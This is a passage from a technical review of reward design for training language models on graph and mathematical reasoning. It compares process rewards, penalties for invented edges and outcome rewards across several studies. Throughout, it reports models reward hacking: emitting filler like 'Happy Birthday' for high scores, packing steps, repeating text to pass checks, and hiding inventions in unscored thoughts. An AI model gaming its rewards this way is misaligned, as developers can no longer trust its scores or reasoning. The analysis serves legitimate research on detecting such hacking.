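The bonus, meant to discourage trivial matches, is 0.3 if the chain names at least two entities and zero otherwise. A further factor reduces the reward for repetitive chains. The cap of 1.5 has no effect with these values, since full coverage plus the bonus comes to 1.5. The final answer adds 0.1 if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

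The formula ignores the relations between the entities. If the graph records that a drug may be unsafe in pregnancy, a chain that recommends the drug in pregnancy gets the same coverage as one that warns about it, because both name the same two entities. The training summary in the paper's appendix describes extracting facts from the chain and verifying them, but the formula counts only entity words.

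The same reward can be worked out for question A, taking nodes 0, 1 and 2 as the entities on the path.

| Chain | Answer | Nodes named | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges 0–1 and 1–2 form a path | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1.6 |
| Edge 0–2 joins the nodes, bypassing node 1 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1.6 |
| Edge 0–2 joins the nodes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 1.2 |
| No edges join nodes 0, 1 and 2 | No | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |
| (No chain) | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0.1 |

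A chain that invents edge 0–2 can earn as much as the sound one by mentioning node 1 in passing. It can meet the two-entity minimum by repeating nodes 0 and 2 from the question. A wrong answer that names all the entities also scores higher than a right answer that names none. Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question, and with two rollouts GRPO gives the higher-scoring one the same positive advantage however small the gap. If those two responses were sampled together, training would reinforce the wrong answer.

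How often this happened is unknown, because Kansal and Jha measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the chains were true. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning with the path reward, on questions whose paths had one to three edges. The model answered 83.6% of 3,675 test questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a model trained on worked examples alone. The gain was largest, at 11.1 percentage points, on questions that needed five edges, which neither model had seen in training.

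Experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model show how much of such a gain the path reward accounts for.

| Reward in the reinforcement stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (worked examples only) | 70.9% |
| Path reward alone | 79.3% |
| Right answer 1, wrong answer 0 | 79.5% |
| Right answer 0.1, wrong answer −1 | 79.5% |
| Path reward, with right answer 1 and wrong answer 0 | 68.0% |
| Path reward, with right answer 0.1 and wrong answer −1 | 82.2% |
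| All the rewards tried, including keywords | 55.2% |

Reinforcement learning on answers alone produced most of the improvement, and the path reward added 2.7 points. Combining the same path reward with an ordinary reward for correct answers took the model below its starting point. Results varied by 14 points depending on how the final answer was scored, which calls for repeated runs, but Kansal and Jha report only one figure for each setting. The drop to 55.2% also cannot be attributed to the keywords, because that mixture included a reward for sharing words with an expert's reasoning.

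### Good steps that pay for bad ones

Even if a reward scores every step correctly, a model can exploit how it combines the scores. Suppose each true step earns 1 point and each invented step loses 1. On question B, the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 leads to a wrong answer but still earns +3, because it has four real edges and only one invented edge, 2–3.

Reinforcement learning usually sums the scores from each step onwards to get that step's credit. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this summation for much of the reward hacking that occurs when developers train models against process reward models. In their example, a nine-step response to a mathematics problem, the first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out with several errors. The process reward model correctly gave the faulty steps negative scores, but the first step still received a credit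 of +2.54 because the positive scores in the sum outweighed the negative ones. Training on such credits encourages planning and discourages attempts at the solution, so the model learns to plan without solving the problem.

Their method, called PURE, judges a response by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step receives zero:

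credit of step t = min(score of step t, ..., score of the last step), if t is at or before the worst step

credit of step t = 0, if t comes after it

A program multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others. The rest of the training code stays the same. In the nine-step example, this lowered the probability of every step, especially the first faulty one. On question B, the chain's value would be −1 instead of +3. The drawback is that once a chain contains one invented edge, a second adds little or no penalty.

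Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math models, using a process reward model trained on human step labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the 7B model reached 49.3%.

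The minimum only delayed the hacking. At around step 270, the process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. The researchers recorded correct answers but did not use them in this version of the reward, so correctness gave them the independent measure of quality needed to test for hacking. The model had learned to write phrases like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point. A program that looked up edges would not penalise them either, since they contain no invented edges.

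The model also gamed the reward by packing its whole response into one enormous step. This happened because an alternative version of the method favoured the response with fewer steps when two responses had the same overall process score.

Supplying the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable. Average accuracy rose to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, and without it the averages are within a point of each other. Smaller gains of about three to four points on two other base models suggest that the mixture helps somewhat. Summation still collapsed at step 25 when correct answers were supplied.

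Even the mixed reward failed in one run, after the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores. At step 361, long and very repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. Marking such responses as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition check missed.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of process reward models in general, arguing that rewarding the answer can work better in reinforcement learning because noisy step scores lead to severe reward hacking.

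*SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in knowledge graphs and calls it "risk compensation". Several paths may lead from a disease to the right answer, but only some are sound reasons for it. A path that passes through irrelevant symptoms can still score well if its other steps are good. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being sound prevents this. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.74 but the product is 0.07, which later steps cannot raise.

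Multiplying the probabilities of the steps favours short paths. A ten-step path whose steps are each 95% likely to be sound scores 0.60, while a two-step path with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 scores 0.62. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second score, which estimates how much of the question the path still has to cover. For example, if a question calls for a route from a disease to a gene to a type of RNA, a path that has reached only the gene still has to reach the RNA.

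In the main test, a model had to rank a sound path above a flawed one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the combined score was correct 95.3% of the time on medical questions, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary process reward model and 91.5% for one that only multiplied. Across three base models and three sets of questions, multiplication alone did worse than the ordinary model in eight of nine comparisons. Preventing compensation was therefore not enough by itself, and the bias against length may have outweighed its benefit.

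These results also provide little evidence about how training on the scores would affect invented edges. Chen and colleagues used the scores to guide a search through the graph, not to train the model that writes the reasoning. The search can follow only edges that exist, so its bad steps are usually real edges that are irrelevant to the question.

### Jumps to the right answer

A chain can also make no progress for several steps and then state the correct result without deriving it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "Miracle Step" in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied correct answers with unsound reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on answers alone, and human annotators sorted the faults into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by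 a quantity that might be zero. Others included generalising from a few cases and making an error that happened not to affect the answer.

To find out where these results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other faults. They think the model had probably memorised many answers before this training began, although they acknowledge the link is only a correlation.

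Their remedy is a rubric, a list of what a sound solution to a particular problem must show. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model learned to score each whole solution against them from 0 to 10. When this score replaced the outcome reward in training, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. The researchers also gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of problems it solved at least once with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. For a further 21% of problems, the model reached the right answer but never by sound reasoning.

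One kind of fault, errors that did not affect the answer, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer and more detailed solutions. They argue that the model was not gaming the rubric score through length, because longer responses were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But that correlation does not show whether longer responses earned a higher reward. The large rise in sound solutions is better evidence against gaming.

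Even among solutions that received 10 out of 10 from the rubric, 17.6% had unsound reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and also judged the final results, but a comparison with human judgements found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

A model can rarely recall the answer for a randomly generated graph, but it can guess yes or no and then has to justify the guess. A program can catch an invented edge by looking it up in the graph, but a bare claim such as "so they are connected" contains no edge to look up.

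## A reward that penalises invented edges: the rule and its results

Zhang and colleagues built this kind of lookup into a reward for connectivity and shortest-path questions. Several of them had already studied models trained to reproduce solutions to synthetic graph problems, in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024). Those models did fairly well when the wording or the numbers changed, but struggled with new kinds of reasoning and with real-world tasks. Of the three remedies in that study, further training on feedback looked the most promising for real-world tasks, and their reward work develops it.

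### How the program reads a response

The model uses tags to divide its response into three parts: its thoughts, a step-by-step reasoning process and a final answer. The tags let the program find the reasoning steps, and it checks each one by looking up the nodes and edges in its NetworkX copy of the graph.

The program splits off the thoughts and never uses them again, so a model could include edge 0–2 there without penalty, as long as it kept the edge out of the numbered steps.

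A response in the right format earns a small reward. The paper's main text and appendix give different values for this reward, and the examples below use the appendix's 0.1. The discrepancy matters little once the model has learned the format, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any points that every rollout earns.

### Scoring a connectivity response

The program computes the reward for a connectivity question as follows:

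1. Start at 0.
2. Add 0.1 if the response has the expected format.
3. Score each step. A step that refers to a node or edge missing from the graph scores −2. Otherwise, a correct logical statement about the graph scores +0.05 and anything else scores 0.
4. Average the step scores and add the average to the total.
5. Add 1 if the final answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues compare this process reward with a "solution-based" version that omits items 3 and 4, leaving only an outcome reward with a small bonus for format.

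The test for missing elements comes first, so a step that cites three real edges and one invented edge scores −2. A step with two invented edges also scores −2.

Read literally, the rule also penalises true denials such as "there is no edge 2–3", because they refer to an edge that the graph lacks. Zhang and colleagues note that their code may differ from the published outline in minor ways, so it may handle denials separately. A model can also avoid the problem on question B by listing the nodes it can reach from node 0, citing only edges 0–1 and 1–2, and concluding that node 5 is not among them.

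The next table shows the scores for three responses to question A (whether nodes 0 and 2 are connected). Each response has four steps and the right format.

| Steps | Answer | Average step score | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0's only neighbour is 1. 0–1 is an edge. 1–2 is an edge. A path joins 0 and 2. | Yes | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| Node 0 is in the graph. Node 2 is in the graph. 0–2 is an edge. A path joins 0 and 2. | Yes | −0.4625 | 0.6375 | 1.1 |
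| 0–1 is an edge. Node 0 has no other neighbour. 3–4 is an edge. 4–5 is an edge. | No | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

In the second response, three steps score 0.05 each and the invented edge scores −2. The average is (0.15 − 2) / 4 = −0.4625, and the total is 0.1 − 0.4625 + 1 = 0.6375.

If these three responses formed a GRPO group, the outcome reward would give both correct answers an advantage of +0.71 and the wrong one −1.41. Under the process reward, the advantages would be +1.23 for the sound chain, −0.02 for the chain with the invented edge and −1.21 for the wrong answer. Training would reinforce the sound chain more strongly and have almost no effect on the one with the invented edge. That chain still scores well above the third response, whose steps are all true but whose answer is wrong.

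### Scoring a shortest-path response

The program scores steps in shortest-path questions in much the same way, giving 0.05 to each step that states a valid fact or makes an update that fits the logic of finding a shortest path.

The lookup covers nodes and edges but not weights. On the five-node NLGraph problem, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave edge 2–3 a weight of 1 instead of 3. That step would pass the test for missing elements because the edge exists, then score 0 for being false. A step with an invented weight therefore misses a bonus of 0.05, while one with an invented edge loses 2 points before averaging.

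The answer must give both a path and its length. The table shows how the program would score several answers to the same NLGraph problem, where the best route from node 3 to node 1 goes through nodes 2 and 0 and has a length of 5.

| Answer | Points for the answer |
|---|---|
| Path 3, 2, 0, 1, length 5 | +1 |
| Path 3, 2, 0, 1, length 3 | 0 |
| Path 3, 2, 1, length 6 | 0 |
| Path 3, 1, length 1 (no edge joins 3 and 1) | −2 |
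| No path or no length | 0 |

A model that is unsure of an edge scores higher by giving no path than by guessing wrongly. The program averages only the step scores, so the −2 penalty for an invented path applies in full.

The outline requires the stated length to be right and the path to be valid in the graph, but does not specify whether the program adds up the weights along the path. If the program doesn't, the path 3, 2, 1 with a stated length of 5 would earn the full point, although its real length is 6.

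Both versions of the reward check the answer in the same way. For shortest-path questions, even the outcome reward penalises invented nodes and edges, but only those in the final path.

### Results on synthetic graphs

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 500 questions per task. They tried both rewards with two training methods, GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. A reward can determine which response is preferred, but the size of the difference between the two responses' rewards has no further effect. Some runs started from the original model and others from a copy already trained on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), for a total of 16 combinations.

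Under GRPO, the process reward led to higher accuracy than the outcome reward on both models. Qwen reached 97.2% compared with 95.0% in one comparison, and 96.7% compared with 80.5% in another. The corresponding figures for Llama were 93.2% and 81.7%, and 93.5% and 59.2%. The smallest gap, 2.2 percentage points, could easily change if the researchers repeated the training. The other three range from 11.5 to 34.3 points and are much harder to attribute to chance.

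Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO did not reliably help. In two of the four combinations of model and reward, the fine-tuned copy was clearly worse after GRPO than the model trained with GRPO alone. DPO depended more on fine-tuning. It never beat supervised fine-tuning when applied to the original model, but it improved on the fine-tuned copy in two of four cases.

The Llama results need more caution because training was unstable and some reported models had made fewer passes through the data than others. Some runs, especially with GRPO, collapsed and left the model worse on the synthetic questions than before training. For three Llama settings, the researchers therefore reported saved versions from about 3.2 passes instead of the usual eight. These settings include both rewards without prior fine-tuning, so the process reward did not prevent the instability.

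Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.951 between a model's reward and its accuracy on the synthetic questions, which they take as proof that the reward is effective. But a correct answer earns 1 of the 1.15 points available, so reward and accuracy would rise together even if the step scores were useless. The correlation also does not show whether the steps became more truthful.

### Results on other tasks

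Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models in eight settings with a hidden graph structure. They used 1,000 questions per setting, except for the two Blocksworld settings, which have only 500 each. The table describes the settings and gives the results for Llama after fine-tuning and GRPO. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Proscript, which is scored by the ordering constraints a response satisfies.

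| Test | Task | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Answer yes or no by combining several facts | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | Fill blanks so that several facts all hold | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| WikiDYK, reliability | Answer open trivia questions | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| WikiDYK, factual | Judge trivia statements true or false | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| ExplaGraphs | Decide whether one sentence supports or counters another | 70.0 | 65.7 |
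| Proscript | Put the steps of an everyday task in order | 37.3 | 40.4 |
| Blocksworld, planning | Plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks | 37.0 | 26.2 |
| Blocksworld, verification | Judge whether a plan works | 38.0 | 69.0 |

The process reward and the outcome reward each did better on four of the eight tests. Their average gains over the untrained model were almost the same, at 36.5% for the process reward and 36.7% for the outcome reward. These are relative gains, so tests on which the untrained model did very badly strongly affect the average. Across all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the process reward had no consistent advantage outside synthetic graphs.

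Training with either reward had mixed effects. On five of the eight tests, at least one trained model improved significantly on the untrained one (p < 0.01). Requiring only one improvement among 16 combinations is a lenient standard, although chance alone would be expected to produce only about one such result in 128 comparisons. Some models also got significantly worse on some tests. Overall, accuracy on synthetic graphs had a slight negative correlation with average performance on the other tasks (−0.336).

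The clearest improvement was in Blocksworld planning, which resembles path-finding because each move leads from one arrangement of blocks to another. Training on rewards alone raised Llama's success rate by 129.7%, and fine-tuning the model before reward training raised it further. The fine-tuned model in the table still solved only 37% of the planning problems.

Zhang and colleagues then added real-world data, fine-tuning Qwen on 300, 1,200 or 6,000 labelled examples from six of the tests before running GRPO on synthetic graphs with the process reward. The GRPO stage improved 6 of the 18 results, none of them significantly. Proscript scores fell every time, for example from 85.1% to 78.9% with 6,000 examples. Models also often answered a multi-step question correctly but got its individual steps wrong when asked about them separately.

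### Whether the penalty caused the gains

The process reward clearly worked better on synthetic graphs, but no run removes or resizes the −2 penalty while keeping the rest of the reward fixed. The two versions of the reward differ in whether they score steps, so a gain could come from the penalty, the bonus for correct steps, or both.

The bonus may have driven much of the training, particularly in the later stages, when most answers were right and few steps contained inventions. The penalty is 40 times the size of the bonus, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward can still produce a large difference in advantage. Suppose a group has only two rollouts, which both answer correctly and invent nothing, but one has four correct steps out of four and the other has three. Their rewards are 1.15 and 1.1375, and their advantages are +1 and −1. The outcome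 reward would give both rollouts 1.1, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

For shortest-path questions, the outcome reward already subtracts 2 points for an invented path in the answer, so both rewards in the comparison include a penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also do not report how often the models invented nodes or edges before and after training, so the accuracy figures have several possible explanations. The models may have stopped inventing edges, or they may have become better at searching while inventing as many as before. They may also have moved their inventions to the unscored thoughts. The reward program already flagged every offending step, so recording the counts would have taken almost no extra work. A useful follow-up would set the penalty to 0, keep everything else the same, and compare accuracy and the number of inventions.

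### Training on answers alone

Two other groups trained similar models on graph problems with different kinds of feedback. Their accuracy figures cannot be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues because the questions differ, but the comparisons within each study are informative.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, used GRPO without any step rewards. They collected 50 tasks on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, sampled from real networks, with 2,000 training questions and 100 test questions per task. The reward depends on the type of answer:

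- An answer with a single correct value earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise.
- An answer that is a set earns its Jaccard index, the number of items it shares with the correct set divided by the number of different items in the two sets together.
- When a question has many correct answers, a program checks the one given. For a Hamiltonian path, which visits every node exactly once, it confirms that every edge exists and that no node is missing or repeated.

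An invented edge in a path therefore earns no points but incurs no penalty. A set that contains an invented item can even keep most of the reward. In the running example, the neighbours of node 1 are 0 and 2. The answer "0, 2 and 3" includes an invented neighbour and earns 2/3, while the answer "0" omits one and earns 1/2. Under this rule, one invented item always lowers the reward less than one omitted item.

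The main models were trained first on about 4,500 worked solutions and then with 300 steps of GRPO. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | After worked solutions | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 32.1 | 51.3 | 66.2 |
| Does this edge exist? | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| List a node's neighbours | 65 | 89 | 93 |
| Connectivity | 74 | 98 | 96 |
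| Shortest path | 35 | 78 | 70 |

Rewarding only the answers produced a large overall gain. It also improved the model's reading of the graph, because some of the questions were directly about edges and neighbours. Such questions reward true statements about a graph without any inspection of the reasoning steps, but they do not guarantee that the model will be as accurate about edges while solving a longer problem.

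GRPO did not improve on the gains from worked solutions in connectivity or shortest paths, the two tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. The small declines may be due to chance, since each task had only 100 questions. Guo and colleagues found evidence of another cause in their 3-billion-parameter model. They suspected that training on all 50 tasks favoured the easier ones, where correct rollouts are more common. When they trained only on the harder tasks, which include shortest paths, accuracy on the "hard" group rose from 41.3% to 48.5%.

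Training also changed how the smaller model solved shortest-path problems. Before training, it often tried Dijkstra's algorithm, which requires keeping a running list of distances, and made mistakes. In one case it stated that node 4 had no edges, although an edge joined it to node 7, so it forgot a real edge rather than inventing one. After GRPO, the model mostly switched to breadth-first search, which explores a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. An outcome reward can thus steer a model towards methods with fewer opportunities for error, though the accuracy figures do not show how many invented edges remained in the model's chains of thought.

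The larger model also improved on unfamiliar sets of graph problems, with its average rising from 44.7% to 57.1% on GraphWiz and from 28.8% to 41.1% on GraphArena. But on GraphArena's shortest-distance questions, which identify nodes by name instead of number, accuracy fell from 70% to 62% on the easy problems and from 44% to 35% on the hard ones.

### A trained judge for graph steps

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners*, scored the steps with a process reward model, GraphPRM, instead of a lookup. GraphPRM estimates the probability that a step is correct given the question and the steps before it. It covers errors that the lookup misses, including faulty calculations and invalid conclusions.

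The training data contained 118,189 solutions with 394,165 labelled steps. Most of the data came from programs that ran standard graph algorithms and turned each run into written steps. The programs then introduced errors into some steps by adding or removing nodes or edges, misdescribing the graph's structure or making a wrong calculation. The rest came from a language model's attempts at the problems. The researchers located the first error in each attempt by sampling many continuations from different points and checking how often they reached the right answer. Five volunteers each reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 94% to 96% of the labels.

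In one published example, the task was to decide whether a directed graph had a path from node 1 to node 0. Node 1 led only to node 2, which led only back to node 1. A wrong solution invented an edge from 1 to 4 and found a path through it. GraphPRM gave that step 0.25, while every step in a correct solution scored at least 0.84.

In another example, GraphPRM failed to penalise an invented edge. The model had to list the nodes with an edge to node 3, and one step stated that node 3 was connected to itself. The graph had no such edge, but GraphPRM gave the step a score of 0.898. The final answer was still correct because the model ignored the supposed edge. Checking the step against the graph's edge list would have caught the mistake. If developers used GraphPRM to train a model, it would reward that invention almost as highly as a true step.

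Peng and colleagues first used GraphPRM to choose among responses without further training. Qwen2.5-7B produced eight candidates per problem, and the baseline was the most common answer. Best-of-N selection used GraphPRM to score finished solutions, while beam search used it to score partial solutions after each step and continued from the best ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

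| Method | Average of ten tasks | Connectivity | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 37.0 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| Best-of-N with GraphPRM | 38.3 | 49.7 | 14.0 |
| Beam search with GraphPRM | 41.6 | 79.3 | 7.3 |

Most of the gain from beam search came from the connectivity task. Without it, the average gain falls from 4.5 percentage points to 1.0. The connectivity baseline was also so weak that guessing would have beaten it, since the answer was yes for half the questions.

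The source of the step labels mattered too. When GraphPRM learned only from the algorithm runs and their planted errors, beam search scored 36.0%, slightly worse than taking the most common answer. With only the labels from sampled solutions it scored 39.7%, and with both kinds 41.6%. Planted errors, including invented edges, were therefore not enough to teach the judge to guide a search. The judge's size also mattered. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a 7-billion-parameter model did worse than it did by taking the most common answer, whereas a lookup is equally accurate whatever the size of the model it checks.

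Finally, Peng and colleagues used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. For each problem, the preferred response was the best one from a GraphPRM-guided beam search, and the rejected response was the wrong one with the lowest step score. For the comparison run, they paired right and wrong responses at random.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by answer | Pairs chosen with GraphPRM |
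|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6 | 35.5 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 53.6 | 55.8 | 58.5 |

Step scores helped in both cases, but their advantage over choosing pairs by answer shrank from 7.5 points to 2.7 when the model had already learned from worked solutions. Part of the gain may also come from better examples rather than better judgement of the steps, because beam search gives DPO preferred responses that ordinary sampling might rarely produce. A fairer test would draw both sets of pairs from the same pool of responses.

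## Why penalising invented elements is a partial defence

Zhang and colleagues never tested their −2 penalty apart from the rest of the reward, so the case for it still rests largely on argument. For the penalty to guarantee sound reasoning, four claims would have to be true:

1. A program can tell exactly and cheaply whether a graph element exists, so a model cannot learn to write inventions that pass the check.
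2. A chain without invented elements is sound.
3. The model gets its answer from the chain it writes.
4. Nothing else in the reward pays for bad reasoning.

Only the claim about checking holds up, and it depends on two conditions.

### Checking that an element exists

An edge is either in the prompt's list or not, and looking it up takes far less compute than asking a second model to judge the step. A trained judge can also give an invented edge a high score, as GraphPRM did with 2–3, and training on such scores would make similar inventions more common. A lookup treats 2–3 like any other missing pair, however plausible it seems.

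The penalty works only if the prompt contains the whole graph. If the graph is incomplete, as most knowledge graphs are, the absence of a node or edge does not show that a claim about it is false.

The other condition is that the program recognises every claim. If a model writes "one move from node 0 brings us to node 2" and the program does not recognise this as a claim about an edge, the step scores 0, while "0–2 is an edge" would score −2. The model can learn to avoid the penalty this way without planning to, because rollouts vary in wording and GRPO reinforces whichever wording scores best. Designers could also give unreadable steps −2, but this would penalise correct steps with unusual wording.

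### Unsound chains made of real edges

The table gives four chains for question B, which asks whether nodes 0 and 5 are connected. None contains an invented element. The rewards follow Zhang and colleagues' rule, and the advantages are calculated as if the four chains formed a GRPO group.

| Chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0's only neighbour is 1. Node 1's neighbours are 0 and 2. Node 2's only neighbour is 1. Node 0 cannot reach node 5. | No | 1.15 | +0.60 |
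| 3–4 is an edge. 4–5 is an edge. Node 0 is in the graph. | No | 1.15 | +0.60 |
| 0–1 is an edge. Node 1 has no other neighbour. Node 0 can reach only node 1. | No | 1.117 | +0.53 |
| 0–1 is an edge. 1–2 is an edge. 3–4 is an edge. 4–5 is an edge. A path joins 0 and 5. | Yes | 0.14 | −1.73 |

Only the chain at the top is sound. The one below it makes three true statements that don't support its answer, but it gets the same reward. The chain that omits edge 1–2 loses 0.033 points and still gets a positive advantage because its answer is right. The chain that answers yes draws an invalid conclusion from four real edges. That conclusion lowers its step score by only 0.01, and nearly all of its lost reward comes from the wrong answer. On a question whose correct answer was yes, training would reinforce the same kind of invalid inference.

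In a knowledge graph, an unbroken path of real edges can fail to support a claim because its edges stand for different relations. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that G. H. Hardy was Srinivasa Ramanujan's academic advisor. A path leads from Ramanujan to a formula he is known for, and from the formula to Hardy, who studied it. Both edges are real and the path ends at the right person, but it does not show who advised whom. Many earlier systems rewarded a program for reaching the right entity, and *RANGER* argues that this often reinforces paths that prove nothing. The problem does not arise in connectivity questions, where any path of real edges between two nodes proves that they are connected, so training on these questions gives a model no practice in telling relevant paths from irrelevant ones.

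A chain can also be true at every step and still not establish its answer. In the five-node NLGraph problem, a model could add up the path 3, 2, 0, 1, get 5, and declare it the shortest without considering any other path. Every statement, including the answer, is true, but nothing in the chain rules out a shorter path. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking, which means reaching the right answer by guessing, searching or partial checking instead of the derivation the problem calls for. They warn that step-level checks may miss it, because each step can be valid by itself.

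On hard science and mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues' detector, a panel of language models, classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers as hacked, depending on the model, including 21% of GPT-5.5's. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, the detector agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It found 61% of the hacks, so Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. But these figures also imply that about a third of the detector's flags fell on solutions the experts had accepted, so the lowest rates could be too high.

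### Whether the written chain produces the answer

A reward for the chain improves the model's reasoning only if the model does its reasoning in the chain. Zhang and colleagues examined this indirectly by comparing a model's answer to a whole question with its answers to the parts. For example, one StrategyQA question is whether Adam Sandler skips celebrating Easter. They asked separately which religion celebrates Easter and what Sandler's religion is, and used another model to judge the replies. They left out parts that depend on earlier replies, such as whether the two religions differ. For Knowledge Crosswords, they filled in the correct words and asked whether each resulting fact was true.

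The table shows how often each model got at least one part wrong, calculated from the proportions in the study. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | StrategyQA, right answers | StrategyQA, wrong answers | Crosswords, right answers | Crosswords, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Worked solutions to synthetic graphs | 57% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
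| Best reward-trained model | 54% | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| 300 real-world examples | 60% | 68% | 94% | 99% |
| 1,200 real-world examples | 68% | 78% | 86% | 91% |
| 6,000 real-world examples | 69% | 81% | 92% | 97% |

More than half of the right answers on StrategyQA, and nearly all of those on Knowledge Crosswords, came from models that failed at least one part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be hallucinating its final answer or may have reached it by a route the researchers did not intend. They consider both undesirable.

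The alternative route explains much of the Crosswords result. In one published example, the model chose the right option but, when asked separately, replied that Christina Ricci had not acted in *The Man Who Cried*. Three of the four options named Ricci, so the model could choose among them using facts about the other actors and films. The test is also strict, because each question has several facts and one wrong reply counts as a failure. Every fact was true once the researchers had filled in the blanks, so a model that tended to reply "false" would fail almost everywhere. The failure rate is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, which suggests that these replies reveal little about how the model chose its option.

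On StrategyQA the parts matter more, since wrong answers had a failed part more often than right answers did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But the questions are yes-or-no, so a model can get half of them right by guessing. The share of right answers with a failed part grew after training on real-world examples, which paired questions with answers and may have taught the model to answer directly. Zhang and colleagues report a similar increase on Knowledge Crosswords, but they measure right answers with a failed part as a share of all questions, and the share of right answers that had a failed part fell.

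The comparison also shows that when the model got every part of a StrategyQA question right, it still got the whole question wrong between 21% and 32% of the time. (The study's figures of 25% and 46% are ratios of wrong answers to right ones.) A penalty for false facts cannot help with these failures, because the model had the facts but did not combine them correctly.

These results provide little evidence about the penalty itself. Judging by its accuracy, the reward-trained model in the table was trained with an outcome reward and no step scores. A model trained with the process reward appears only in the comparison on Proscript, the step-ordering task. It satisfied 60.5% of the ordering constraints when it wrote the whole sequence, and judged 57.3% correctly when asked about them one at a time. The untrained model's figures were 59.2% and 57.5%. The researchers also put every part to the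 model in a separate prompt, so its replies may not match what it wrote in its chain of thought.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the written chain itself by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each model first wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and then gave its path. A program replayed the record and checked every operation. Some models learned from correct records. Others learned from records swapped between problems, so each maze came with the search of a different maze but its own correct path.

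The table gives results on mazes with randomly placed walls. The later rows follow further training with GRPO.

| Stage | Correct records: solved | Correct records: solutions with a valid record | Swapped records: solved | Swapped records: solutions with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 0% |
| GRPO checkpoint 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% | 0% |
| GRPO checkpoint 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 98.5% | 0% |

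The models trained on swapped records solved more mazes than those trained on correct records, although none of their right answers came with a valid record. Training on either kind of record still helped. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on answers solved 10.0%, compared with 79.9% with correct records and 83.3% with swapped ones. For the models trained on correct records, GRPO raised accuracy while the share of valid records fell by almost half, although validity stayed around 97% to 98% on the mazes without loops. *Position* (2025), which describes similar maze experiments, points out that most such training rewards only the solution, so it does not favour valid records.

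In these mazes, the free cells are the nodes and moves between neighbouring cells are the edges. A step into a wall cell adds an invented node to the record, and a jump between distant cells adds an invented edge. The checking program also rejects records that misuse real cells, for example by closing a cell that is not on the list of cells waiting to be explored. A penalty for invented elements would cover the wall cells and the jumps but not the misuse of the list.

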